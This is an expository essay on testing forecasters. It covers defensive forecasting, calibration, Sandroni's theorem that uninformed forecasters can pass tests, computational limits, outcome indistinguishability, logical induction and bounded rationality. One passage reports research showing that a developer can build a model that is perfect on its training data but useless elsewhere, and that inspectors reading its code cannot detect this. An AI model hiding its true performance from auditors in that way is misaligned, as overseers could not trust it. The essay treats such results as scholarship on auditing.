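Whatever happens, F·Z is then never positive, so the new day never pushes the totals further in the direction they already point. Since |Z + F|² = |Z|² + 2F·Z + |F|², the squared length of Z grows by at most |F|² a day. If |F| never exceeds M, the length of Z after T days is at most M√T, and the length of the average is at most M/√T. With 100 checks that each add between −1 and 1 a day, |F| is at most 10, so after a million days every check's average is within 0.01 of zero.

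We still need to show that she can always find such a p. In most tests of this kind, each entry of F is the day's error, y − p, times a weight that depends on x and p. The condition then becomes (y − p)S(p) ≤ 0, where S(p) is the sum of the weights multiplied by the matching entries of Z. If S(1) is zero or more, she forecasts 1, because y − 1 can't be positive. If S(0) is zero or less, she forecasts 0. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. If S is continuous, it equals zero somewhere in between, and she forecasts that point. A computer can find it quickly by repeatedly halving the interval.

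None of this assumes anything about the weather. The bound holds even if an adversary reads her forecast each day before choosing the weather.

### A trader who never makes a profit

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced the method in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005) as a betting game. A trader announces how many tickets S(p) he would buy at each possible price p, with negative numbers for sales. The forecaster then sets the price, the weather determines the ticket's payoff y, and the trader gains S(p)(y − p). Vovk and colleagues prove that if S is continuous, the forecaster can keep the trader from gaining on any day. She picks a price at which he wants no tickets, if there is one. If he would buy at every price, she sets it at 1, where a buyer can't profit, and if he would sell at every price, she sets it at 0, where a seller can't.

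Traders like this can stand in for statistical tests. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, a trader who starts with $1 and never goes into debt has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching $C. Conversely, for any event that the forecaster's theory gives a probability below δ, some trader is sure to end up with more than 1/δ dollars if the event happens. So a statistician who would reject the theory after some improbable event could instead have grown rich by betting on that event. The forecaster who sets prices defensively is unexploitable by a continuous trader, with ε equal to zero, even if she knows nothing about the weather.

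The restriction to continuous traders is essential. The statistician Philip Dawid described weather that is wet whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and dry otherwise. A trader who buys one ticket below 0.5 and sells one at 0.5 or above makes at least 50 cents a day from this weather. The forecaster cannot set a price that stops him, because his demand jumps from +1 to −1 without passing through zero. Against continuous traders, the defensive forecaster's prices converge to 0.5. Her forecasts are systematically wrong, but nobody who reads them to only finitely many decimal places can detect it.

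Defensive forecasts can look sensible in practice. Vovk and colleagues ran one version on 1,000 random bits, and its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule that tracks the frequency of ones so far. When they added 1,000 zeros, its forecasts fell fairly quickly.

### Calibration without knowledge

The best-known forecast test is calibration, which requires rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. It does catch people who don't try to game it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that optimistic pundits gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

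But a calibrated forecaster can be less useful than an uncalibrated one. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated. One who says 0.9 for every wet day and 0.1 for every dry day is more useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, but isn't calibrated, because it always rains after a forecast of 0.9 and never after a forecast of 0.1.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that an uninformed forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather if she may randomize. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the work that followed, give a short proof that uses the minimax theorem. Let the forecaster choose only from 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. Her loss is her calibration score,

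C = Σ (share of days with forecast p) × (frequency of rain on those days − p)²,

where the sum runs over the possible forecasts. Suppose nature has to move first, by committing to some random way of generating the weather and telling her what it is. She can then calculate the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over a long enough period her expected score is at most 1/k. By the minimax theorem, she also has a single randomized strategy that achieves this score when nature moves second. That strategy can't depend on how nature behaves, since it has to work against everything nature might do.

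As with the guard and the thief, nature must choose each day's weather without seeing the forecaster's random draw for that day. If nature could see the draw, or if the forecaster didn't randomize, Dawid's weather would defeat her. She doesn't need much randomness. If her defensive calculation gives 0.89, for example, she can announce 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2.

A tester might respond by checking calibration on selected days. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that an uninformed forecaster can eventually pass any countable collection of such checks. Computer programs can carry out only countably many of them, so the forecaster can pass them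 all in the long run, whatever computable patterns they test for.

### Sandroni's theorem

In another paper of the same year, Sandroni proved that the problem isn't specific to calibration. He considered any test that meets two conditions:

1. The tester reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days.
2. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the true process is.

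For every such test, some randomized forecasting algorithm passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes. The forecaster has to know the test, but doesn't need to know anything about the process that generates the outcomes.

The proof again starts with nature moving first. Suppose nature picks a process at random from a list, and the forecaster knows the list and the odds. A random choice among processes is itself a process with its own correct probabilities, so she can announce those and pass, by the second condition. Since she has a good reply to any such choice, a version of the minimax theorem gives her one strategy that works whatever nature chooses.

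A one-day test helps explain the result. If ε is 5%, the tester can fail a forecaster only when she gave the actual outcome a probability of 5% or less. Otherwise he would fail too many true experts. A forecaster who says 50% is therefore safe. In longer tests the safe forecasts are harder to find, but the tester is still weak because he has promised not to fail a true expert in any possible world.

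Giving the tester more time doesn't help. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) let the tester wait as long as he likes before failing a forecaster, but he may use only the outcomes and the forecasts she actually made. An uninformed forecaster can still pass with a probability as close as she likes to a true expert's. Keeping the test secret may not help either. Foster and Vohra note that if she knows which tests the tester might use and how likely each one is, she can treat the mixture as a single known test.

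### What limits on computing time change

Sandroni's theorem shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but puts no limit on how long it takes to run. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) constructs a test that meets both of Sandroni's conditions. However, an uninformed forecaster can pass it only by solving a problem that most computer scientists think is intractable.

In this test, the tester reads the outcomes as a binary message. The early days encode a number m, and the later days may encode its prime factors. He fails the forecaster only if the later days do encode the factors and her forecasts, once m was known, gave that sequence of outcomes a probability below ε. He can check this quickly, because multiplying numbers and recognizing primes are both easy.

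A true expert rarely fails, because each m has only one correct factorization, and if its true probability is below ε, it turns up less than a fraction ε of the time. But an uninformed forecaster who passes on every sequence must give a probability of at least ε to the correct factors of every number. Anyone could then factor m by giving it to her as past weather and drawing the following days at random from her forecasts. If ε is 5%, this takes about 20 attempts on average. Fortnow and Vohra also describe a harder test, which she can pass only if she can solve every problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. They concluded that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms.

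By contrast, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) proved in *Can theories be tested?* that if nature is a polynomial-time algorithm, every polynomial-time test that true experts pass with high probability can also be passed with high probability by an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster.

| | Tester | Nature | Uninformed forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandroni | Any test with a fixed end | Anything | Passes, given unlimited computing time |
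| Fortnow and Vohra | Linear time | Anything | Passes only if she can solve hard problems |
| Chung and colleagues | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Passes in polynomial time |

All three results assume that true experts pass. Fortnow and Vohra limit the tester's computing time, as do Chung and colleagues, so the difference between their results lies in the limit on nature. The definition of an efficient nature matters, because Fortnow and Vohra also describe a nature that is easy to run. It picks two large primes at random and outputs their product, followed by the primes. Any forecaster who passes their test against this nature can factor such products on average. If Chung and colleagues' later theorem applied to this nature, there would be an efficient way to factor these products.

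So unless factoring is easy, the later theorem can apply only to a nature that efficiently generates each outcome from the outcomes so far. The nature that picks primes instead stores the two primes, while the forecaster sees only their product. The two results therefore differ in whether nature may have hidden information that no efficient observer could compute from the public record.

An honest expert who knows exactly how the primes are picked, but not which ones came up, also fails the factoring test, just as the charlatan does. The "true expert" in these theorems knows the correct probability of each next outcome, which here means knowing the factors. The test detects access to the secret or an extraordinary ability to compute, which is not quite what people usually mean by understanding a process. Many real processes have hidden parts too, such as a company's unpublished accounts,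 although few are hidden as thoroughly as the factors of a product of two large primes.

Replacing "efficient" with "computable" leads to a similar split. *Expressible inspections* (2013) presents a computable test that true experts pass and no computable strategy can game. A strategy that could solve the halting problem, which no computer program can do, could game it.

### Outcome indistinguishability

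Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, accept that a predictor can pass tests without finding the truth, and ask what passing is worth. They consider predictions about individuals, such as each patient's chance of surviving five years. A predictor p̃ assigns a probability to each patient i. An adversary, which they call a distinguisher, receives a patient's file with an outcome attached. The outcome is either what really happened, o\*, or the result õ of tossing a coin that lands "survived" with probability p̃(i). The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers if, for every A in the class,

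|Pr[A(i, o\*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

This resembles the definition of a pseudorandom generator, except that the predictor's simulation must be indistinguishable from reality rather than from a random string.

It also differs from a forecast test. A forecaster tries to pass as often as possible, whereas this predictor has to make the distinguisher output 1 exactly as often as it would for real outcomes. Suppose a distinguisher is more likely to output 1 when two groups of patients have similar survival rates. If the real rates differ, the predictor has to reproduce the difference. This distinguisher couldn't be a test in Sandroni's sense, because a true expert would fail it whenever the rates differ.

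Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access to a predictor and illustrate them with a medical board that audits it. At the first level, the board sees only patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each of those patients. At the third, it can query the program about any patient, including invented ones, and at the fourth, it can read the code.

If the board sees the predictions for the sampled patients, the requirement is equivalent to multicalibration, or calibration within every subgroup in some large collection. If each distinguisher is a circuit of size s, a predictor of size about s/ε² is enough, however complicated nature is. The construction starts with any predictor, searches for a distinguisher that can tell its outcomes from real ones, corrects the predictions in the direction that distinguisher reveals, and repeats. Each correction brings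 the predictions closer to nature's probabilities by at least a fixed amount, so the process ends within about 1/ε² rounds.

Allowing queries makes the predictor much larger, because each new version has to contain copies of the previous one to answer the distinguishers' questions. With q queries, the size grows to about s times q to the power 1/ε², and if ε is 0.1 that power is around 100. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of counting certain patterns in networks, Dwork and colleagues prove that no construction can avoid this kind of growth in general. In their proof, if the predictor is right about some moderately hard problems, the board can query it for those answers and use them to check its predictions on harder problems that the board could not solve alone. This gives a technical reason to let auditors query the risk scores that courts use, instead of only showing them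 past predictions.

The guarantee doesn't imply that the predictions are close to the truth. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient method can tell from the files which are which. A predictor that gives everyone 50% is outcome indistinguishable, even though it is wrong about every patient. A doctor with only those files and a realistic computer can't do better. A new blood test might separate the two groups, and the old predictor would then no longer be outcome indistinguishable.

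Access to a model's code can't make up for a lack of new outcomes either. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022), in *Spoofing Generalization*, show under cryptographic assumptions that a developer can build a model that is perfect on its training data but no better than a coin toss on other data. Under the same assumptions, no efficient inspector without fresh examples can reliably tell this model from an accurate one, even after reading the code and the training data. An inspector who can collect fresh examples needs neither, because he can count the model's errors on them.

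### How a tester can catch her

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the tester sees only the forecasts that the forecaster actually makes. The tester could instead ask her on the first day for a complete theory, with a forecast for every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of complete theories that rarely rejects the truth and that no uninformed forecaster can be confident of passing. It uses forecasts such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after" before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow. Their earlier theorem shows that a test must use such predictions to succeed. The main drawback is that an uninformed forecaster can take an extremely large number of days to fail, and that number depends on her theory.

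The tester could also rule out some kinds of weather in advance. If he knows that every day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others, the impossibility result no longer applies. But Olszewski and Sandroni observe that he can then estimate that chance himself and doesn't need an expert. The same objection seems to apply to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), which gives a successful test for processes in which the order of the days carries no information. Such a process behaves like a coin of unknown bias, and the tester could learn that bias by watching.

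Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, answers this objection better. The tester starts with his own probabilities over possible processes, updates them as the data arrive, and passes an expert only if she predicts sufficiently better than he does. This usually separates informed experts from uninformed ones. The test fails some informed experts, but only where the tester would have quickly learned the true probabilities without them, so he loses little by rejecting them. Pomatto (2021) shows more generally that the best tests compare the forecaster's predictions with those of a hypothetical Bayesian observer.

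Comparing two forecasters is often easier than judging one. In the alternating-weather example, suppose one forecaster always says 0.5 and another says 0.1 and 0.9 on the right days. We can compare them by multiplying the probabilities each gave to what happened. After ten days the first forecaster's product is 0.5¹⁰ and the second's is 0.9¹⁰, so the comparison favours the second by about 357 to 1, even though the calibration test rejected her. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved that if one of two forecasters knows the true process, a comparison of this kind identifies her unless the other's forecasts were close to hers, as *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) summarizes the result.

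Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. On the days when one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9, the frequency of rain can't match both forecasts.

These methods can find the expert only if there is one. Foster and Vohra report that if all the forecasters are uninformed, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test however the data turn out. Scoring rules have the same limitation. A logarithmic score, for example, ranks two forecasters well, but the tester would need to know how unpredictable the weather really is to tell whether the better one is as good as possible.

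The problem also changes with what the forecaster can learn and how she is paid. In *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) model a tester who pays according to how the theory performs and an expert who can acquire information to improve on the best current theory. They argue that testing can then separate experts from non-experts, because only experts can improve the theory this way.

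### When passing is all a user needs

People who use forecasts may not care whether the forecaster knows anything. They want to make good decisions, and defensive forecasts can guarantee that in a limited sense. Suppose a user takes whatever action would be best if each forecast were the true probability. Perdomo and Recht bound his regret in three steps:

1. His actual total cost is close to the cost that the forecasts implied he would pay.
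2. The cost that the forecasts implied for him is no more than the cost they implied for any fixed action, since he chose the best action each day by their lights.
3. The cost that the forecasts implied for each fixed action is close to what that action would actually have cost.

So he does nearly as well as if he had taken the best fixed action in hindsight every day. The forecaster can ensure steps 1 and 3 by keeping two more running totals small. If the weather can change the cost of any action by at most B, his total regret after T days is at most 2B√(2T). If B is $1, the bound is about $283 over 10,000 days, or less than 3 cents a day.

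The deterministic version of this result requires the loss from his chosen action to vary smoothly with the forecast. A rule of carrying an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 40% violates this requirement, because a tiny change in the forecast can change the decision. Dawid's example relies on such a jump, and the usual remedy is again for the forecaster to randomize slightly.

I think this reply to Sandroni succeeds for users whose decisions the test covers.

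It is weaker for everyone else. If the weather alternates each day and the forecast is always 0.5, a user can match the best fixed action and still do badly, like the guard whose thief alternates between buildings. The forecaster can fix this by including yesterday's weather in the checks, so that the user competes with every rule that is a simple function of it. But someone has to think of including it, and no algorithm can guarantee in advance that any rule in the comparison will be good.

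Users are worst served when their largest losses come from events not yet in the record. Foster and Vohra give the example of fund managers, whom investors often judge by the Sharpe ratio, a measure of average return relative to its variability. A manager can use derivatives to earn small, steady gains while taking on the risk of a rare but enormous loss, and may look excellent for years before the loss occurs.

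## Logical induction and traders with limited computing time

Coherence requires an agent to be certain even of digits of π that she has never calculated. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 mathematically implies that it is, so the laws of probability require her to be at least as confident about the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent therefore can't learn anything by doing a calculation, although she can still learn from observations such as how a coin lands.

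Real reasoners are often unsure what a known program will print because they lack the time to run it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty. It proposes, roughly, that no polynomial-time trader should be able to make unlimited money by trading at the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount. Prices that meet this standard are called a logical inductor.

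### Prices, proofs and traders

On each day n, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. As before, a ticket on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true.

The reasoner learns which sentences are true from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner should price sentences correctly well before their proofs arrive.

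Until then, traders hold tickets of uncertain value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every "world" that the list has not yet ruled out. A world labels every sentence true or false. The labels must respect "and", "or" and "not" and make everything on the day's list true, but they need not meet any other requirement, so some worlds make the same digit of π both a 7 and an 8 until the process rules this out. The requirements are this weak because a program can check them for any finite set of sentences, whereas no program can check in general whether a set of sentences is free of contradictions.

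A trader has time polynomial in n to write down its strategy for day n. The strategy is a formula that converts prices, up to and including that day's, into orders to buy and sell. The formula has to be continuous, so a tiny change in prices can't make the orders jump. For example, a trader might use only the rule that two negations cancel out. It compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the price difference. If the prices are 50 and 60 cents, it buys a tenth of a ticket at 50 cents, sells a tenth at 60, and makes a cent, whatever the sentence means.

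A trader wins, or exploits the prices, if the set of its plausible net worths is bounded below but not above. This set contains every value that its cash and tickets take, on any day n, in any world consistent with that day's list.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. From then on every ticket is worth $1 in every remaining world, so after 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead. The trader exploits the prices because its losses can never exceed $5 while its gains grow without limit.

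A trader can also win with tickets that never pay out. Suppose the process can prove "A or B" but can never prove or refute either one alone. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the twenty tickets together are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat this indefinitely.

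The definition allows every trader to make some profit, as long as each trader's gains stay below some finite limit. No single limit applies to all traders, since any trader could double its stakes.

### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can set such prices for any deductive process. Their construction has four steps.

1. List all the traders. The program goes through every pair of a computer program and a polynomial f. On day n it runs the program for at most f(n) steps. If the output is a valid strategy, it uses that strategy, and otherwise this trader does nothing. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on the list.
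2. Cap their losses. For each trader and each whole number b, the program makes a copy that can lose at most b dollars. It shrinks the copy's trades whenever they could take its net worth below −b in some remaining world. A trader who would never have lost b dollars trades exactly as before.
3. Combine them into one firm. The firm carries out the trades of trader k, capped at b dollars, multiplied by 2^(−k−b). Trader k joins on day k, so the firm has only finitely many traders to consider each day. Its total losses can't exceed the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.
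4. Find prices at which the firm can't profit.

For a single ticket, the last step is the defensive forecaster's method of finding a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. With many tickets, the demand for each can depend on the prices of all the others, so the program has to find all the prices together.

Suppose every price is adjusted at once by adding the number of tickets the firm would buy at the current prices (or subtracting the number it would sell) and then limiting the result to between 0 and 1. The firm's formula is continuous, so this adjustment is too. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved, so the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only tickets priced at $1 and sells only tickets priced at $0, and neither trade can make money in any world.

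The theorem doesn't give the location of the fixed point, whose coordinates may not be fractions. So the program tries sets of fractional prices one after another until it finds a set at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. Over all days, the firm therefore gains less than $1.

Suppose some trader exploited these prices. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on all the other traders combined, so its own gains would be unlimited. Since the firm's gains are less than $1, no such trader exists.

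### Why every price settles down

Garrabrant and colleagues derive each property of logical inductors by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. The simplest property is that the price of each sentence converges.

Suppose the price of some sentence doesn't converge. Then there are numbers p and ε > 0 such that the price is below p − ε infinitely often and above p + ε infinitely often. A trader can try to exploit this by buying at the low prices and selling at the high ones, but a rule that switches abruptly from buying to selling isn't continuous. The trader's risk can also grow without limit. If it buys 10 tickets in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, it makes a profit each time but risks more and more, so its net worth has no lower bound.

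The trader avoids both problems by never holding more than one ticket and by trading gradually. Let h be the fraction of a ticket it holds. It buys part of the missing 1 − h when the price falls below p − ε/2, and all of it when the price is below p − ε. It sells part of h when the price rises above p + ε/2, and all of it when the price is above p + ε.

Let B be the total quantity it has bought so far and S the total it has sold, so that h = B − S. It never pays more than p − ε/2 per ticket and never receives less than p + ε/2, so its cash is at least

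(p + ε/2)S − (p − ε/2)B = (ε/2)(B + S) − ph.

Since p and h are at most 1, the trader is never more than $1 down, even in a world where its ticket is worthless. Because the price keeps swinging, the trader holds a full ticket infinitely often and none infinitely often, so B + S and its cash both grow without bound. With p at 50 cents and ε at 10 cents, each round trip makes at least 10 cents. This trader would exploit such prices, so a logical inductor's prices must converge.

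The limiting prices are also coherent. If a theorem's price converged to 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a ticket every day for a profit of about 5 cents each.

### Learning faster than the proofs arrive

Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve. A program could price every sentence at $0 and raise a sentence's price to $1 when a proof of it became available. Logical inductors are interesting mainly because their prices can reflect a pattern long before the proofs are available.

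Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all its inputs. For each n, the claim that it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n can be proved by running the program, but the proof might not arrive until day 10ⁿ. Even so, the inductor's price for the nth claim on day n converges to $1. Otherwise, a trader could exploit the inductor by buying a claim whenever it cost less than 1 − ε, holding it until its proof arrived, and then buying another. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who starts to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new, unproved formulas after seeing enough earlier ones confirmed.

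The same argument works for patterns that are only statistical. Let the nth claim be that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit in time. Suppose that no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of these claims whose share of true claims differs from 10%. Then the price of the nth claim on day n converges to 10 cents. If the price kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy 1,000 tickets at those moments for $80 and collect about $100. The trader again has to wait until its old tickets settle before buying many new ones.

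Inductors also learn how claims relate to each other. If exactly three of every seven claims in a series are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

However, a logical inductor can look poorly calibrated even when its prices are right. Suppose the claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each block are all true or all false, depending on a single hard-to-compute digit. The right price for claims in each new block is 50 cents, and the inductor learns to set that price. But each block has more claims than all the earlier ones combined, so the overall frequency of true claims keeps swinging. A tester who compared that frequency with 50% would fail the inductor on most days.

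Inductors can also handle claims about their own prices, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". This sentence poses the same problem as the weather in Dawid's example, and the restriction to continuous traders helps in the same way. The price on day n converges to 50 cents and ends up so close that no trader can tell which side it is on.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner with limited time. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. I think this is the best argument for the criterion, because most of those ten have no obvious connection to money.

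### Wrong for a million years

All these guarantees concern the limit. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so it could price every sentence at zero for the first million years. Traders would make a great deal of money in that time, but only a finite amount, which the criterion permits. The defensive forecaster's guarantee is much more useful in this respect because it limits the average error after any given number of days.

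Part of the problem is unavoidable. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any ε, a deadline after which the sentence's price would always exceed 1 − ε if the sentence were a theorem. Then we could determine whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the price. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a sentence isn't a theorem, its price converges to something below $1, so it would eventually miss one of its deadlines, and we would know that no proof exists. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems, so no program can calculate the deadlines. This argument doesn't rule out deadlines for simple patterns, but the criterion doesn't supply those either.

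The criterion can also reject prices for being too accurate. An oracle that posts the limiting prices from the first day, for example, charges nothing for a ticket on any false claim about a digit of π. A trader can then buy n tickets on the nth claim whenever that claim's price is practically zero. On day n the process hasn't yet refuted the claim, so there is still a world in which those tickets are worth n dollars. The trader has risked almost nothing and its plausible net worth has no upper bound, so it exploits the oracle, even though all the tickets it buys this way turn out to be worthless.

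This happens because the definition counts paper profits. It counts them because a ticket on a sentence that the process can never prove or refute never pays out, so paper profits are the only kind a trader can make on it. Counting them stops an inductor from becoming certain about such sentences. If the price of such a ticket fell towards zero, a trader with $1 could buy one at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would end up with infinitely many tickets, and there would always be a world in which each was worth $1.

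We could instead count only worlds that agree with everything the process will ever prove. The oracle would then be safe from the trader that collects false claims about π, but not from a similar one that bets on undecidable sentences. Suppose the language can describe an endless series of coin tosses about which the process proves nothing. The first m tosses have 2^m possible results, so the oracle must price at least one of them at 2^(−m) dollars or less. A trader can spend $1 on each possible result in turn, selling its old tickets at cost before it buys new ones. For larger and larger m, it will at some point hold at least 2^m tickets on a result that might be right.

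### A reasoner slower than every trader

The algorithm is far too slow to use because it simulates a growing number of traders and searches through possible prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal and leave open whether a practical version with simpler traders and approximate prices would work well.

Part of a logical inductor's slowness follows from the criterion itself. If its prices could be computed in polynomial time, a trader could compute today's price for the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents" before submitting its orders. That price would determine whether the sentence was true, so the trader could buy it for less than 50 cents if true or sell it for 50 cents or more if false, making at least 50 cents each time. A logical inductor must therefore do more computation than any of the traders it is supposed to withstand.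 In encryption, by contrast, a scheme that runs quickly is supposed to defeat adversaries who run for much longer.

The inductor finds patterns by trying every polynomial-time method. It also cannot direct its effort toward the claims most closely related to a particular conjecture, the way a mathematician can.

### Any deductive process, and any market

An inductor for one deductive process may not learn anything. A program could contain its own theorem prover for Peano arithmetic, set its prices from that, and ignore the deductive process's output. It would satisfy the criterion for Peano arithmetic, but if we connected it to a process that reported the pixels of a camera image, it would learn nothing about the image, and a trader that did could exploit it.

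A better test of a learning method is therefore whether it satisfies the criterion for every deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does, since its prices on day n depend only on what the process has output by then. The process can also supply facts from outside mathematics, so an inductor given a camera feed would learn to predict the image.

Their construction finds prices by simulating traders, but the criterion doesn't require a logical inductor to do so. Even so, any prices that satisfy the criterion are the prices of some market in which every polynomial-time trader takes part. Each trader's gains at these prices are limited, so we can scale the traders down until their combined gains could never exceed, say, $10. We then add one more trader who takes the other side of every trade. This trader can never lose more than $10, so it never goes broke if it starts with that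 much. With this trader included, purchases equal sales at the original prices.

This result describes all logical inductors, regardless of how they work internally. They can differ only in how much money the polynomial-time traders have and in what the extra trader does. I wouldn't conclude much more from it, because the extra trader can behave in almost any way and so can account for nearly everything peculiar to a given inductor.

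### Claims that nobody can verify or refute

Prediction markets normally deal with claims that someone will eventually settle. They can also handle claims that events could only prove or only disprove. A ticket on "Bob will die" pays if he dies. A ticket on "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 immediately, on condition that the holder returns the money if Bob dies. But neither method works for "there is a date after which no war ever breaks out". Events can't settle that claim, because a war could follow any period of peace, and any war could be the last.

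Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, look for a way to bet on claims like this. Settling a ticket on day t using only the cases up to t would pay out on the false claim "there is a largest whole number", since t is always the largest of the numbers up to t. The paper proves that no computable rule can make a ticket's value converge to $1 for every true claim and to zero for every false one, if the claims alternate between "there is" and "for all" often enough.

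Their solution turns the ticket into a game. The holder of a ticket on the last war names a date, or finitely many dates. The other side then names finitely many later days, and the holder wins $1 if no war breaks out on those days. A limited number of moves reduces any claim of this kind to one that people can check. The market price is what traders will pay to play, which need not equal the probability that the claim is true, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge. For example, someone might be sure there will be a last war but have no idea when, so her ticket would be worth little to her.

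They also criticize logical induction for making no use of words like "all" and "some", and for tying beliefs to one formal theory without explaining why anyone should trust that theory. I think the first objection is only partly right. If the process proves that "7 has this property" implies "some number has this property", the inductor learns to respect the implication. But an inductor can see every instance of a general claim confirmed without ever becoming certain of the claim. For example, it can come to expect that no particular computation will find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and still not become certain that there is none. This is a real limitation, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can avoid it while also keeping an open mind about undecidable sentences and being even weakly coherent in the limit.

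### From beliefs to choices

An agent that uses a logical inductor's prices to calculate the expected reward of each option needs good beliefs about what would happen if it chose an option it will not choose. Once the deductive process has refuted "the agent takes option B", the price of that sentence converges to zero, and the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about beliefs conditional on it.

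Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by judging an agent only on rewards it actually receives. In each round the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The adversaries are hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward for taking it. The class might contain every hypothesis that a computer can run within a given time limit. The agent is rational relative to this class if it meets two conditions:

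1. It doesn't overestimate. Over the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
2. It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate only finitely often, the agent may ignore it. If it does so infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations in some rounds, and the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests must fall without limit.

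So the agent can keep turning down a better offer only if it has evidence that the hypothesis doesn't deliver.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known amount x, which varies from round to round, or the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. The reward always matches the promise, so no test can discredit this hypothesis, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x in every round. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, it can't time its tests to coincide with zeros, so the digit averages about 0.5 in those tests. That is more than the hypothesis promised, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

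In the long run, then, the agent's estimates are at least the larger of x and 1/2. Since it can't overestimate, it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the known amount when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent earns about 0.65 a round.

The second example is an offer that pays only if the agent refuses it. Option A pays 1/2. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this round, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know what its own program was about to choose. If the program was about to choose A, B would pay 1 and the agent should choose B. If the program was about to choose B, B would pay 0 and the agent should choose A. No deterministic agent can know all this and always choose the better option.

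Under Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions, the agent must take A almost every time. The hypothesis that recommends A and promises 1/2 is always correct, so the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average. By the standard of regret, this agent does badly. Every time it takes A, B would have paid 1, so it loses 1/2 a round compared with always taking B. But it could never have collected that money. An agent can achieve low regret here by randomizing, if the offer can't depend on the random choices, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require this. They point out that minimizing regret can mean minimizing the reward the agent actually gets.

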